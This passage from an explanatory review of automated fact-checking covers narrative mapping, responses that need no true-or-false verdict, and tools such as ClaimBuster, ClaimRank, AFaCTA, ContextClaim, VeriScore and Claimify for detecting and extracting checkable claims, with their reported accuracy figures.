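A fact-checker who finds the original photograph of Mike Tyson can prove that the T-shirt is fake, but that doesn't establish what Tyson thinks about vaccines, let alone whether they are safe. The Ukrainian fact-checker said that the image was "just a doctored picture" in itself but reinforced anti-vaccination ideas as part of a bigger narrative. A narrative is a general story that many separate posts support, so it can easily persist after one of them is debunked.

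Some researchers have therefore tried to map narratives without checking the posts. In *Searching for Structure in Unfalsifiable Claims* (2022), Christensen, Warburg and colleagues studied comments on whether public toilets should have paper towels or air dryers, a topic on which people hold surprisingly strong views. Their dataset, PAPYER, contains 600 short excerpts from Reddit, which they sorted by hand into 31 groups, including 15 narratives in favour of paper and 8 in favour of dryers. They used these labels only to test their method, because for most topics nobody has a complete list of narratives in advance.

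The method replaces labels with comparisons. Paid workers saw one comment and five others, and chose the two people who would probably be on the first person's side in a debate. Each choice yields several statements of the form "A is closer to B than to C". A program called SNaCK then places every comment on a map so as to minimise

C = 0.1 × C(text) + 5 × C(people).

C(text) is large when comments that a language model scores as similar are far apart on the map. C(people) is large when positions on the map don't match the workers' choices. The weights of 0.1 and 5 give the two parts about equal influence. Comments that share a narrative should end up close together, even if they have few words in common.

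To test the map, Christensen and colleagues checked whether a comment was closer to another from the same narrative than to one from a different narrative. Guessing would succeed half the time. The best map based on text alone succeeded 61.4% of the time, and adding the workers' choices raised this to 67.6%. But the choices did not improve results on a second test, which used a comment's nearest neighbours to predict its narrative (33.1% compared with 33.4%).

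Only about 46% of the comparisons derived from the workers' choices agreed with the researchers' labels, against 41% for random choices. This may be partly because the workers were asked about sides in a debate that basically had two, but were scored against 31 groups. A worker who put "Air dryers blow germs around the room" with "Paper towels are more hygienic" gave a sensible answer but got no credit. A laboratory could test both statements, so some of the claims in PAPYER are falsifiable. That may be an advantage, since a fact-checker could use the map to find checkable claims that support a popular narrative.

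Newer projects use language models for much of this work. In *Studying Disinformation Narratives on Social Media with LLMs and Semantic Similarity*, Inman (2025) scores tweets by their similarity to a chosen narrative and plots the scores over time. One of the narratives is "Transgender people are harmful to society", which no single fact check could settle. A tweet rejecting a narrative may score about as high as one promoting it, because the two can use much the same words.

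Any fixed list of narratives also goes out of date. *Graph-Based Detection of Disinformation Narrative Diffusion between Russian and Ukrainian Telegram Channels* (2026) started with 26 narratives and 360 more specific versions of them. After labelling a sample of 412 messages, the annotators had to add 20 new versions, which they grouped into six new narratives.

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *From Repetition to Recognition*, looked for narratives without a predefined list. A language model extracted claims from each text, software grouped them, and the model summarised each group in a sentence. Two of the researchers judged the sentences and accepted between 47% and 62% as recognisable disinformation narratives, depending on the dataset and the grouping method. Language models could not replace the human judges, because the models' judgements matched each other better than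 they matched the humans'.

The results depended heavily on the grouping method. One dataset covered the war in Ukraine and climate change, but only about 2% of the labels from a common clustering method, at its usual settings, were about climate. The method discards small groups as noise, so a newsroom that relies on clustering could miss a narrative that is just starting to spread. A method based on networks of related claims kept both topics. It also produced many labels from a single claim, and the annotators accepted some of these, perhaps because they knew the story from elsewhere.

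### Responses that need no verdict

Fact-checkers and platforms can respond to a harmful message without rating it true or false. The table applies four such responses to the Tyson picture. Each could also suppress legitimate opinion.

| Response | What it might involve | Risk to legitimate opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation under conduct rules | Removing the picture under a ban on doctored images | Obvious parody disappears too |
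| Added context | Attaching a note with the original photograph | Readers take the note as a ruling on the poster's views |
| Counter-speech | Asking the poster why a boxer's opinion matters | Hundreds of such replies drive the poster away |
| Answering the narrative | Explaining how health agencies monitor vaccine safety | Sincere questions get the same treatment as propaganda |

Conduct rules work best for threats, slurs and calls for violence, because a moderator can remove these without deciding whether anything is true. They work less well when the meaning depends on the speaker. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that automated moderation fails to capture communities' varied attitudes to reclaimed slurs, so a rule meant to protect a group may silence its members. Moderation may also suppress political criticism. GPT-5 classed the sarcastic tweet about Iran's nuclear agreement as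 hate, although a human had labelled it ordinary criticism.

No reasonable conduct rule would cover the *Tribune* story. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* describes a tension between free expression and fighting misinformation, since a platform would have to act against accurate journalism. Adding context is less drastic. On X, volunteers write Community Notes, which appear under a post if enough raters find them helpful. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, examined 29,294 posts whose accuracy users had questioned by asking Grok, X's chatbot. Among the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true, 37.4% dealt with framing, missing context, outdated information or side details rather than disputing the central claim. Notes can thus respond to what a post implies, but only 3.3% of the questioned posts had one on display, and half of those notes appeared more than seven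 hours after a user first questioned the post.

Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes defending questioned posts as not misleading, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing publicly, so they can't help someone whose accurate post attracts unfair suspicion. Wack and Warren also cite experiments in which fact-checks and media-literacy lessons made people more doubtful of true information as well as false.

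Notes may do little to change how the people they correct behave. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) counts satire as misleading if readers might take it for fact, so a comedian whose jokes are often taken literally could be counted as repeatedly posting misleading content.

Counter-speech leaves the post in place and answers it. If someone says that "they" control the media, Costello and colleagues suggest asking who "they" are. The answer may be a company whose holdings anyone can look up, or it may make a coded accusation explicit. In experiments, conversations with an AI have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and Costello and colleagues think humans could do as well if they had comparable evidence available. But the participants had agreed to discuss their beliefs, which people who post abuse may not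 want to do.

Answering the narrative means giving readers information they can also apply to the next post. After the *Tribune* story, a journalist could have explained how many deaths to expect by coincidence soon after vaccination. Suppose that 10 million people get a vaccine and that one in a thousand of them would normally die in a year. About 380 would die within two weeks of the injection even if the vaccine were harmless. A few such stories are therefore weak evidence of danger, though this doesn't rule out that the vaccine played a part in the doctor's death.

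Someone has to decide that a narrative is misleading before answering it, and political views can influence that decision. In a collection of advertisements about climate policy, both of Upravitelev and colleagues' annotators accepted this sentence as a disinformation narrative: "Market-driven energy production is superior to government regulation and restrictive environmental mandates". The software had derived it from 99 advertisements, some of which may well have contained false figures that a fact-checker could correct. But the sentence itself is an ordinary political opinion that many people hold sincerely.

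## How do automated tools find claims worth checking?

Most claim-detection tools judge one sentence or post at a time, so they can't recognise a narrative that emerges only across many posts. Their developers also want them to discard insults, threats and calls to action. Even after that, a single presidential debate leaves more sentences than a newsroom can check. Developers usually have people label example sentences, then use software to look for patterns that separate the labels. The labels matter as much as the software, because a tool trained on the choices of PolitiFact's editors will pick different sentences from one trained on the choices of university students.

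### ClaimBuster

*Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates* (Hassan, Li and Tremayne, 2015) describes the first version of ClaimBuster, which was trained on 1,571 sentences from American debates. Hassan, Arslan and colleagues report in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking* that the team was using 8,231 sentences by 2017. They classed "But I think it's time to talk about the future" as non-factual, "Next Tuesday is Election day" as factual but unimportant, and "He voted against the first Gulf War" as check-worthy.

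ClaimBuster takes a transcript, or the live subtitles of a broadcast, and turns each sentence into a list of numbers. In one example, a candidate says there was a budget surplus when President Bush came into office and the national debt was a little over five trillion. The sentence has 21 words, three past-tense verbs, two number words and one named person. A commercial text-analysis service scored its tone at −0.85 on a scale from −1 (most negative) to 1. The list also includes a value for each of about 6,500 words, which is higher when the word is frequent in the sentence but rare elsewhere. Past-tense verbs and numbers were the most useful clues. About 45% of check-worthy sentences contained a number, compared with 6% of non-factual ones.

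A support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, then compares these numbers with the training sentences. Check-worthy sentences are on one side of the boundary and the other two classes are on the other. A further calculation converts a new sentence's position into a score between 0 and 1:

score(sentence) = P(check-worthy | sentence)

The score estimates how likely ClaimBuster's annotators would have been to call the sentence check-worthy. It does not measure how false or harmful the claim is.

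In tests on labelled debate sentences, ClaimBuster had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.67 for the check-worthy class. All of the 25 highest-scoring sentences were check-worthy, and so were about 94 of the top 100. In a sample of 1,000 political tweets, only 19 of the top 100 were check-worthy, but a perfect ranking would have found just 39, because the whole sample contained no more than that.

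These results provide little evidence that the software learned to recognise importance. About 70% of the factual sentences in the debates counted as check-worthy, so a program that flagged every factual sentence, regardless of importance, would have had a precision of about 0.70 and perfect recall. ClaimBuster also identified only 24% of the unimportant factual sentences.

Even recognising factual sentences is hard. Hassan and colleagues tried an existing program for separating subjective from objective language, and it labelled 574 of 731 non-factual sentences as objective. A sentence can express no opinion and still contain nothing to check, as in "You remember the last time you said that?"

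Arslan, Hassan and colleagues (2020) published the full collection of 23,533 sentences from debates between 1960 and 2016 in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims*. They recruited 405 paid participants, mostly students, and trained them on 40 sentences with explanations. About one in ten of the sentences participants then saw was a hidden test that three experts had already labelled. Participants lost 2.5 points for confusing a non-factual sentence with a check-worthy one, lost 0.7 for any other mistake, and gained 0.2 for a correct answer. Making up for a 2.5-point loss therefore took 13 correct answers. The team used labels only from the 101 participants who had labelled at least 50 sentences and finished with a score of zero or higher.

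This procedure excluded careless workers, but also people who had thought about the question and disagreed with the experts about what the public wants to know. The experts may therefore have influenced the labels more than one would expect from the number of participants. The experts classed the statement that America is "a nation of immigrants" as factual but unimportant, and a promise to make the country energy independent as non-factual. Ni and colleagues, by contrast, accept specific pledges as checkable.

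ClaimBuster gave higher scores, on average, to the sentences that journalists chose to check. In 21 primary debates before the 2016 election, sentences that CNN checked had an average score of 0.433, compared with 0.258 for the rest, and the figures for PolitiFact were almost identical. However, the average for checked sentences was below 0.5, the threshold above which Hassan and colleagues called a sentence highly check-worthy. Social issues accounted for about 9% of the two organisations' checks but only about 2% of ClaimBuster's high-scoring sentences.

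### ClaimRank

Gencheva, Koychev and colleagues trained their software directly on journalists' choices. They first presented the method in 2017 and describe it in *A Context-Aware Approach for Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates* (2019). They collected the comments that nine organisations, including PolitiFact, CNN and The Guardian, had published on four debates from the 2016 campaign. They counted a sentence as check-worthy if at least one organisation had checked something in it.

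Of the 5,415 sentences, 880 met this condition. More than half of those (492) were on only one organisation's list, and only one sentence was on all nine. Gencheva and colleagues explain that each organisation followed its own editorial line and did not try to be exhaustive. The researchers therefore ranked sentences by how worth checking they were, instead of labelling each one as worth checking or not.

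Their software added information about the surrounding debate to ClaimBuster's features. It recorded whether a sentence opened or closed a speaker's turn, whether it named the opponent, and whether applause, laughter or cross-talk followed. It also counted words such as "not" and "never" in neighbouring turns, since journalists often check a claim that the opponent has just denied. A small neural network used these features to estimate the probability that the sentence was worth checking.

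Fact-checkers had checked an average of 60% of the 50 sentences that Gencheva and colleagues' model ranked highest in each debate, compared with 40.5% for the public version of ClaimBuster. When they trained the same type of network on the nine organisations' choices using only ClaimBuster's features, it reached 51%, so about half the improvement came from changing the network and the training labels, and the rest from the added context.

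*ClaimRank* (Jaradat, Gencheva and colleagues, 2018) turned the method into a website for English and Arabic. The site split a pasted text into sentences, coloured each one by its score and could sort them. Users could also ask for the sentences that a particular organisation would be likely to choose. To handle ordinary articles as well as debates, the developers had to leave out features such as the speaker's name and applause. In a test on two debates, both in English and in Arabic translation, fact-checkers had checked about half of the 50 highest-ranked sentences.

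A tool that imitates a particular newsroom is useful to someone who shares its priorities, but it may reproduce habits that others would rather avoid, such as neglecting a subject on which the newsroom has no specialist. The labels also contain errors, because politicians repeat themselves but an article about a debate usually discusses a claim only once. As a result, ClaimRank's developers trained it to treat the same claim as check-worthy in one place and not in another.

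### Full Fact's claim detector

Full Fact wanted a tool that left its staff to judge which claims were important. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues also had a practical objection to rankings, because nobody can know which sentences of a live programme will rank highest until it ends. Their classifier therefore takes one sentence at a time and labels it "claim" or "no claim", using the broad merger of the seven categories described earlier.

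The classifier first converts a sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and word order. It does this with InferSent, a neural network that other researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then uses these numbers to estimate whether the sentence is a claim. The team did not have to choose grammatical clues by hand, as ClaimBuster's developers did. Adding counts of word types and names made no difference.

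The table compares this classifier with the team's own versions of the two earlier systems, which they retrained on Full Fact's data.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Fact's classifier | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| ClaimBuster, reimplemented | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ClaimRank, reimplemented | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The comparison is a little unfair to ClaimRank. Full Fact had no data on applause or cross-talk and refused on principle to use the speaker's identity, so the team had to drop a third of ClaimRank's features. The original versions of both systems also had a different aim, which was to find important claims.

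The classifier may score below 0.83 on live television. The team trained and tested it on 804 claims from political programmes and 766 from Full Fact's own database, and the database claims are probably clearer than the average remark in a studio argument.

A version that sorted claims by category did well on quantities, with an F1 of 0.79, but found only 13% of claims about causes and 4% of those about laws and rules. The data contained few examples of either.

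### The CheckThat! competitions

Full Fact, ClaimBuster and ClaimRank each had their own data, which made it hard to tell whose method was better. The CheckThat! competition has given research teams a common test since 2018. The organisers publish labelled examples, the teams build their software, and the organisers score it on new texts. The competition began with political debates in English and Arabic and later added tweets and other languages, including Bulgarian, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish.

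The meaning of the labels changed over time. *Overview of the CLEF-2018 CheckThat! Lab on Automatic Identification and Verification* (2018) explains that the organisers started with claims fact-checkers had chosen, then marked every repetition in the transcripts by hand. For the Arabic tweets of 2020, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues replaced journalists' choices with the two-stage procedure described earlier. A check-worthy tweet also had to contain one main claim, and 27.5% of 7,500 tweets qualified.

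In 2022, the organisers split the question into four tasks, using labels from Alam and colleagues' questionnaire about pandemic tweets. The examples in the table are invented.

| Label | What annotators had to decide | A tweet that might qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable | Does it contain a verifiable factual claim? | "The hospital opened a second vaccination centre today" |
| Check-worthy | Should a professional fact-checker verify it? | "The hospital has hidden 40 deaths after vaccination" |
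| Harmful | Is it harmful to society? | "Spit at anyone who comes out of that vaccination centre" |
| Attention-worthy | Should a public authority take notice, and why? | "Why does nobody answer the hospital's vaccine hotline?" |

The tweet about spitting contains nothing to check, so a tool trained only on checkability should discard it, while one trained on harm should flag it. The attention label also includes a reason, such as that the tweet blames the authorities or asks a question. This is more useful to a health department than a bare "yes", because a complaint about a hotline and a rumour about deaths need different responses.

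By 2024, the competition had returned to a single yes-or-no question about check-worthiness. Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation*, report best F1 scores of 0.80 for English, 0.73 for Dutch and 0.57 for Arabic. These scores don't show that Arabic is harder, because the texts and labels also differed. The English texts were debate sentences with ClaimBuster's labels. The Dutch texts were tweets about climate change and the Arabic texts were tweets about the war in Gaza, both labelled under Alam and colleagues' scheme.

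The two editions since then have not tested check-worthiness. The 2025 tasks covered subjectivity, claim normalisation (rewriting a messy post as a clear claim), verifying numerical claims, and scientific discourse on the web. In *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*, Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues (2026) describe three tasks for 2026: finding the scientific paper that a post refers to, verifying claims about numbers and dates, and writing a complete fact-checking article. They still put check-worthiness at the start of the process and note that experts have repeatedly called it particularly important. But the competition last compared tools for this step before the strongest language models of 2026 were released.

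### Treating unmarked sentences as unknown

Correcting labels by hand, as the organisers did in 2018, is slow. Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection as Positive Unlabelled Learning*, proposed a statistical alternative. They treat sentences that no journalist has checked as unknown instead of negative, because although a checked sentence was presumably worth checking, an unchecked one may be trivial or the journalist may have run out of time.

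They first train a model in the ordinary way to estimate the probability m that somebody would mark a given sentence. They then estimate c, the share of all check-worthy sentences that people mark, by averaging the model's estimates for sentences known to be check-worthy. The probability that an unmarked sentence is nevertheless check-worthy is

w = ((1 − c) / c) × (m / (1 − m)).

If journalists mark half of all check-worthy sentences (c = 0.5) and the model gives an unmarked sentence a 30% chance of being marked (m = 0.3), then w = 1 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. The sentence appears twice in a second round of training, once as a check-worthy example with a weight of 0.43 and once as a negative example with a weight of 0.57. An unmarked greeting with m = 0.01 has a w of 0.01, so it counts almost entirely as a negative example.

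Wright and Augenstein found that this could make a model too cautious, so they added a step that converts the unmarked sentences with the highest w into full positive examples. They also trained models on Wikipedia, where editors tag statements that lack a source as "citation needed", and then adapted the models to tweets and political speeches. Wikipedia has the same problem as the debates, since editors may have missed some sentences that need a tag.

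The premise is sound, since *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* reported that experts who reread highly ranked sentences found many check-worthy ones that the original labels had missed. The formula is harder to justify because it assumes that journalists mark a random sample of the check-worthy sentences, when in fact they prefer certain speakers and subjects. The method can correct for claims that journalists had no time to check, but not for claims that never interested them. For example, if they hardly ever check claims about local government, m will be low for all such claims, and the method will treat nearly all of them as negative.

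### Fine-tuned models and prompts

Since about 2020, most research teams have replaced handmade features with language models. Developers first train such a model on a huge amount of ordinary text, so that it learns to represent the meaning of words in context. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on sentences labelled as check-worthy or not, until it can estimate the probability that a new sentence is check-worthy. BERT and RoBERTa, two fairly small models, were among the most popular choices in the 2024 competition. The team that won the English contest fine-tuned a larger model, Llama 2, and took the majority verdict of five runs because the results varied. The team could discard 44% of the training examples with almost no loss of accuracy.

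The alternative is to prompt a large model with written instructions and perhaps a few examples. The prompt can contain the same guidelines given to human annotators, so a newsroom can change its definition of a claim by editing a paragraph instead of relabelling thousands of sentences. Hasanain and colleagues report that Majer and Šnajder found that GPT-4 Turbo showed promise at detecting check-worthy claims with very little prompt engineering.

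Instructions do seem to matter. In 2024, one team gave Google's Gemini 600 labelled examples and asked it to answer "True" or "False" without describing the task. It scored 0.49 on the English test and came 25th out of 26 teams. The other teams differed in many ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the missing instructions, but a model that has to infer the definition from examples may easily get it wrong.

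### AFaCTA

A newsroom can't tell when to trust a model's answer to a single prompt. So Ni and colleagues designed AFaCTA to ask in three different ways whether a sentence from a speech can be checked, and then compare the answers. The tool also takes in the sentences before and after it.

1. In the direct answer, the model says "yes" or "no" to whether the sentence contains any objective information. This counts for one vote.
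2. In fact extraction, the model separates the objective from the subjective content, writes out the factual part, and considers whether anyone could verify it. The prompt includes a list of types of fact based on Full Fact's categories, without the troublesome "other" category. This also counts for one vote.
3. In the debate, the model writes one argument that the sentence contains objective information and one that it doesn't. It then judges which is more convincing. Because models tend to favour an argument for its position in the prompt, it judges twice, with the order reversed, and each judgement counts for half a vote.

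A sentence with more than 1.5 of the three votes is a factual claim. The table shows some of the possible outcomes.

| Direct answer | Fact extraction | Debate judgements | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both yes | 3 | Claim, accepted automatically |
| Yes | Yes | Both no | 2 | Claim, for human review |
| No | Yes | Both yes | 2 | Claim, for human review |
| No | Yes | One yes, one no | 1.5 | Tie, for human review |
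| No | Yes | Both no | 1 | Not a claim, for human review |
| No | No | Both no | 0 | Not a claim, accepted automatically |

The debate can change the label only if the direct answer and fact extraction disagree, because two matching votes are enough to decide it. A judge that always prefers whichever argument comes first will produce a split debate, which leads to a tie when the other two steps disagree.

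In the published tests, Ni and colleagues counted every tie as "not a claim". They call this rule arbitrary but necessary for calculating accuracy. In practice, they say, a person should decide these cases, which are the ones where the model is least certain.

AFaCTA was tested with GPT-4 on 816 sentences from governors' speeches that two experts had labelled. All the votes agreed with one another on 49% of the sentences.

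| Sentences | AFaCTA's accuracy | Experts' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All votes agreed (49%) | 98.5% | 94.9% |
| Some votes disagreed (51%) | 74.6% | 90.8% |
| All sentences | 86.3% | 92.8% |

AFaCTA thus made about 6 mistakes on the 398 sentences where the votes agreed and about 106 on the other 418. The experts' figures compare each person's first answers with the labels the two later agreed on, which if anything makes the experts look more accurate than they were. A team could let the software label the sentences where the votes agree, about half the total, and spend its time on the rest.

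Asking the same question repeatedly worked less well. When GPT-4 answered the direct question 11 times and gave the same answer each time, it was right in only 84% of cases. Apparently a model can repeat the same mistake when it approaches a sentence in one way, and a different approach exposes some of those mistakes. The extra steps use much more text, though, with fact extraction using about 6.5 times as much as the direct question and the debate about 8.5 times as much.

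The remaining mistakes in the unanimous group came mostly from missing context and from facts that a sentence only implied. Context can also mislead. In the paper's example of a debate, the sentence being debated expresses thanks that nobody died in a series of storms, but both arguments are about a different sentence, on disaster declarations. Either the model generated arguments about the wrong sentence or the researchers printed the wrong output.

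Ni and colleagues also used AFaCTA's labels to train RoBERTa, which is much cheaper to run than GPT-4. Labels from unanimous votes worked almost as well as labels with human supervision, while labels from divided votes made the classifier worse. Classifiers trained on both the unanimous and the human-supervised labels were more accurate than AFaCTA itself. GPT-4 is old by late 2026 standards, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that agreement between different prompts helps identify reliable labels.

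### ContextClaim

AFaCTA relies on the sentence, the sentences around it and what the model learned in training, which may not always be enough. For example, someone who doesn't know that Phineas and Ferb are cartoon characters could read "Phineas and Ferb would have made the vaccine by now" as a remark about two scientists. *ContextClaim* (Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) therefore retrieves background information before classifying a claim as checkable or not.

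Their system first finds the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in the text. For each name, it retrieves up to five Wikipedia extracts and keeps the one with the highest score. The score is 0.8 times the extract's similarity to the whole claim plus 0.2 times the similarity between the article's title and the name. A language model then condenses the chosen extracts into a summary of about 150 words, and a classifier uses the claim and the summary to label the claim "verifiable" or "not verifiable".

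Li and colleagues tested this on COVID-19 tweets from CheckThat! 2022 and on the governors' speeches. The table gives F1 scores for fine-tuned classifiers with no background and with background summaries written by GPT-4o.

| Classifier | Tweets, without → with | Speeches, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.765 → 0.772 | 0.871 → 0.879 |
| RoBERTa | 0.785 → 0.786 | 0.894 → 0.897 |
| Llama 3 | 0.732 → 0.753 | 0.775 → 0.801 |
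| Mistral | 0.744 → 0.782 | 0.881 → 0.854 |

The three largest gains from background information went to classifiers that had been doing very badly: Llama 3 on both datasets and Mistral on the tweets. Without it, they scored slightly below the F1 that labelling every text as verifiable would produce, which is 0.745 on the tweets and 0.779 on the speeches. Background information made little difference to the better classifiers, and it made Mistral clearly worse on the speeches.

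GPT-4o's summaries improved F1 in 14 of 20 comparisons and accuracy in 13, including tests in which the models received only prompts. The gains were more consistent on tweets, probably because the system found a name to look up in 92% of them, compared with 38% of sentences from speeches. When the prompt contained a few labelled examples, the summaries barely changed F1 on tweets or slightly reduced it.

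The best version was 86.45% accurate on the speeches, compared with 86.27% for AFaCTA, a difference of one or two sentences out of 816. On the tweets it was 79.3% accurate, compared with 76.1% for the winner of the 2022 competition, a difference of about 8 tweets out of 251.

Background information also changed the kind of mistakes the classifiers made. On the 251 tweets, Llama 3 missed fewer verifiable claims (7 instead of 23) but wrongly accepted more unverifiable ones (86 instead of 71), so its total errors hardly changed. RoBERTa, given summaries by Mistral, wrongly accepted fewer unverifiable claims (48 instead of 63) but missed more verifiable ones (18 instead of 13). A newsroom worried about missing claims might prefer the change in Llama 3, while one with little time would prefer the change in RoBERTa.

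Many of the false alarms occurred because the system found information about a claim's subject rather than about the claim itself. For the tweet "Alaska made history this year", it found an accurate description of Alaska's geography, and the classifier labelled the claim verifiable, although the tweet doesn't include what Alaska did. Three people who rated a sample of summaries gave GPT-4o's an average of 2.93 out of 3 for relevance, but only 1.62 for usefulness in deciding whether the claim was verifiable. An encyclopaedia article can confirm that a person or place exists, but not that there is evidence on a new claim about them. To establish that, the system would have to search for evidence on the claim itself, which is the resource-intensive work that claim detection is supposed to reduce.

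Even the Wikipedia search takes time. Li and colleagues' system handles about three claims a minute, so it would take more than seven hours to process a debate with as many sentences as one from 2016, unless it handled several claims at once. This makes it better suited to a backlog of posts than to a live broadcast. Wikipedia may also have little on a person or event that has just become news.

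## How do tools separate the checkable part of a statement from the rest?

After software flags a sentence, a fact-checker still has to work out what is being claimed, because the sentence may include an opinion, a pronoun that refers to someone in another post, or several claims. Researchers have automated this step too, partly to help fact-checkers and partly to check the long answers that language models write.

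An invented post shows the steps: "The minister bought shares in the vaccine maker in March, the mandate came in April, and the reporter who asked was sacked in May. Wake up." Suppose it replies to a 2025 news story about the health minister, Dana Holt, and a vaccine company, Corvane. The story mentions that a reporter, Sam Reed, had asked Holt about the company.

| Step | What the software does | Result for the post |
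|---|---|---|
| Span detection | Marks the words that contain the claim | Everything up to "in May" |
| Selection | Discards whatever evidence could not settle | "Wake up" disappears, if it is still there |
| Disambiguation | Works out what unclear words refer to | "The minister" is Holt, "the vaccine maker" is Corvane and "the reporter" is Reed |
| Decomposition | Splits the text into single statements | A share purchase, a mandate and a dismissal |
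| Decontextualisation | Adds what each statement needs to stand alone | Names, job titles and the year |

Few tools include all five steps, and some combine several in one prompt. The result is a list of three claims:

1. Health Minister Dana Holt bought shares in Corvane in March 2025.
2. A vaccine mandate began in April 2025.
3. Sam Reed, a reporter who had asked Holt about Corvane, lost their job in May 2025.

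A fact-checker can test all three claims, and all may be true. But the post implies that Holt profited from the mandate and that Reed lost the job for asking about it. That accusation is not on the list because the post never states it. The software removed "Wake up" as uncheckable, although it was the only explicit sign that the writer meant readers to connect the three events.

### Marking the claim and discarding the rest

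Span detection keeps the speaker's own words. In *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization*, Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov (2025) describe how two of them and a colleague labelled spans for X-CLAIM, a collection of about 7,000 social media claims in English and five Indian languages. The X-CLAIM team took posts that fact-checkers had already examined and used software to match each post's words to the fact-checker's summary. The span ran from the first matching word to the last. If a fact-checker had summarised the invented post as "Minister bought vaccine shares before mandate", the span would end at "mandate" and leave out the reporter. A span also includes any insult between the matching words, and it can't replace "the minister" with a name.

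Some tools separate out the checkable parts of a statement by writing new sentences. FActScore, a 2023 method for checking biographies written by language models, splits a text into "atomic facts", each containing one piece of information. SAFE, published in 2024, reuses FActScore's splitting prompt for a wider range of subjects. It also makes vague references specific and removes claims it classifies as irrelevant.

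Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticize both methods for treating everything in a text as verifiable. SAFE's output included "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. It ignores advice, fiction and opinion. In texts written by GPT-4, it found an average of 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of recent non-fiction books, but only 0.03 in short stories.

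Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's for 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. The design of the comparison favoured VeriScore, because the judges had to look for the list with the least unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

A claim that is verifiable by this definition may still be hard to verify. Annotators compared 320 of the extracted claims with up to ten Google results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. Some of the inconclusive claims were too general, such as one that referred to "a systematic review" without identifying it. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster successor, adds a condition to the definition, that reliable sources such as Wikipedia could settle the claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses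 VeriScore, running it on GPT-5 to measure how factual other models' answers are.

### Claimify and ambiguous sentences

Many sentences are only partly checkable. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) presents Claimify, a Microsoft Research tool that can rewrite such sentences. In its selection step, a language model keeps the sentence, rejects it or removes the unverifiable part. For example, given a sentence about neutron stars that spin at "mind blowing speeds", up to 600 rotations per second, the model drops "mind blowing" and keeps the figure. The model makes this choice three times, and the sentence moves to the next step if the model finds verifiable content at least twice.

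Claimify's disambiguation step looks for unclear references, as in "They will update the policy next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both areas, or that each benefited in one. The test is whether readers who saw the context would probably agree on the meaning.

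If they would not, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It would therefore probably extract nothing from the post about the minister without the news story. This avoids checking a claim about the wrong minister, but a fact-checker could ask the poster which minister they meant.

The last step splits the sentence and puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". Readers can then see which words the software added.

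Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web. They compared it with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a 2024 method that splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. All four used GPT-4o, which also did most of the scoring. For the last column of the table, GPT-4o rewrote each claim to include all the available context, and the researchers checked whether searching Google for the rewritten claim led to a different verdict.

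| Tool | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable content captured | Unverifiable content kept out | Verdicts that changed with full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 13.0% |

VeriScore extracts claims conservatively and misses 44% of the verifiable content. DnD and SAFE capture much more of it, but they also keep most of the opinion. Claimify best balances capturing verifiable content with leaving out opinion, though missing context could still change the verdict on about one in nine of its claims.

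Claimify had some advantages in this test. Three annotators labelled which sentences contained a factual claim, and one of them, an author of the paper, settled disagreements. The annotators' guidelines and Claimify's prompt share many examples, including "Technological progress should be inclusive" as an unverifiable statement. The labels therefore follow Claimify's definition of a claim, which the other tools were not given.

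The researchers also left out the sentences that Claimify discarded as ambiguous, so these did not count as misses. That probably affected only about 1% of sentences, because Copilot's text is fairly clear. The share would be larger for social media posts, but they did not test the tool on those.

### How splitting changes the meaning

Some statements change meaning when software splits them. Song and colleagues give the example of a statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct. A historian can look for evidence of that precedent. If a tool extracts "impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct" as a separate statement, it turns a historical claim into an opinion.

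Attributions can disappear in the same way. When GPT-4o divided the Copilot answers into elements for scoring, it turned "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" into a plain statement about light. That does little harm because Einstein was right. But if a tool shortens "the opposition says Holt broke the law" to "Holt broke the law", a fact-checker may test an accusation that the speaker only reported.

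The tools also add details. One extracted claim described the Curiosity rover as NASA's, which is true but was not in the answer. Another placed critics of the Eiffel Tower at the 1889 World's Fair, although the answer said only that the tower was built for the fair and that some critics disliked it. The second kind of addition is more dangerous, because a fact-checker might refute it and blame the author.

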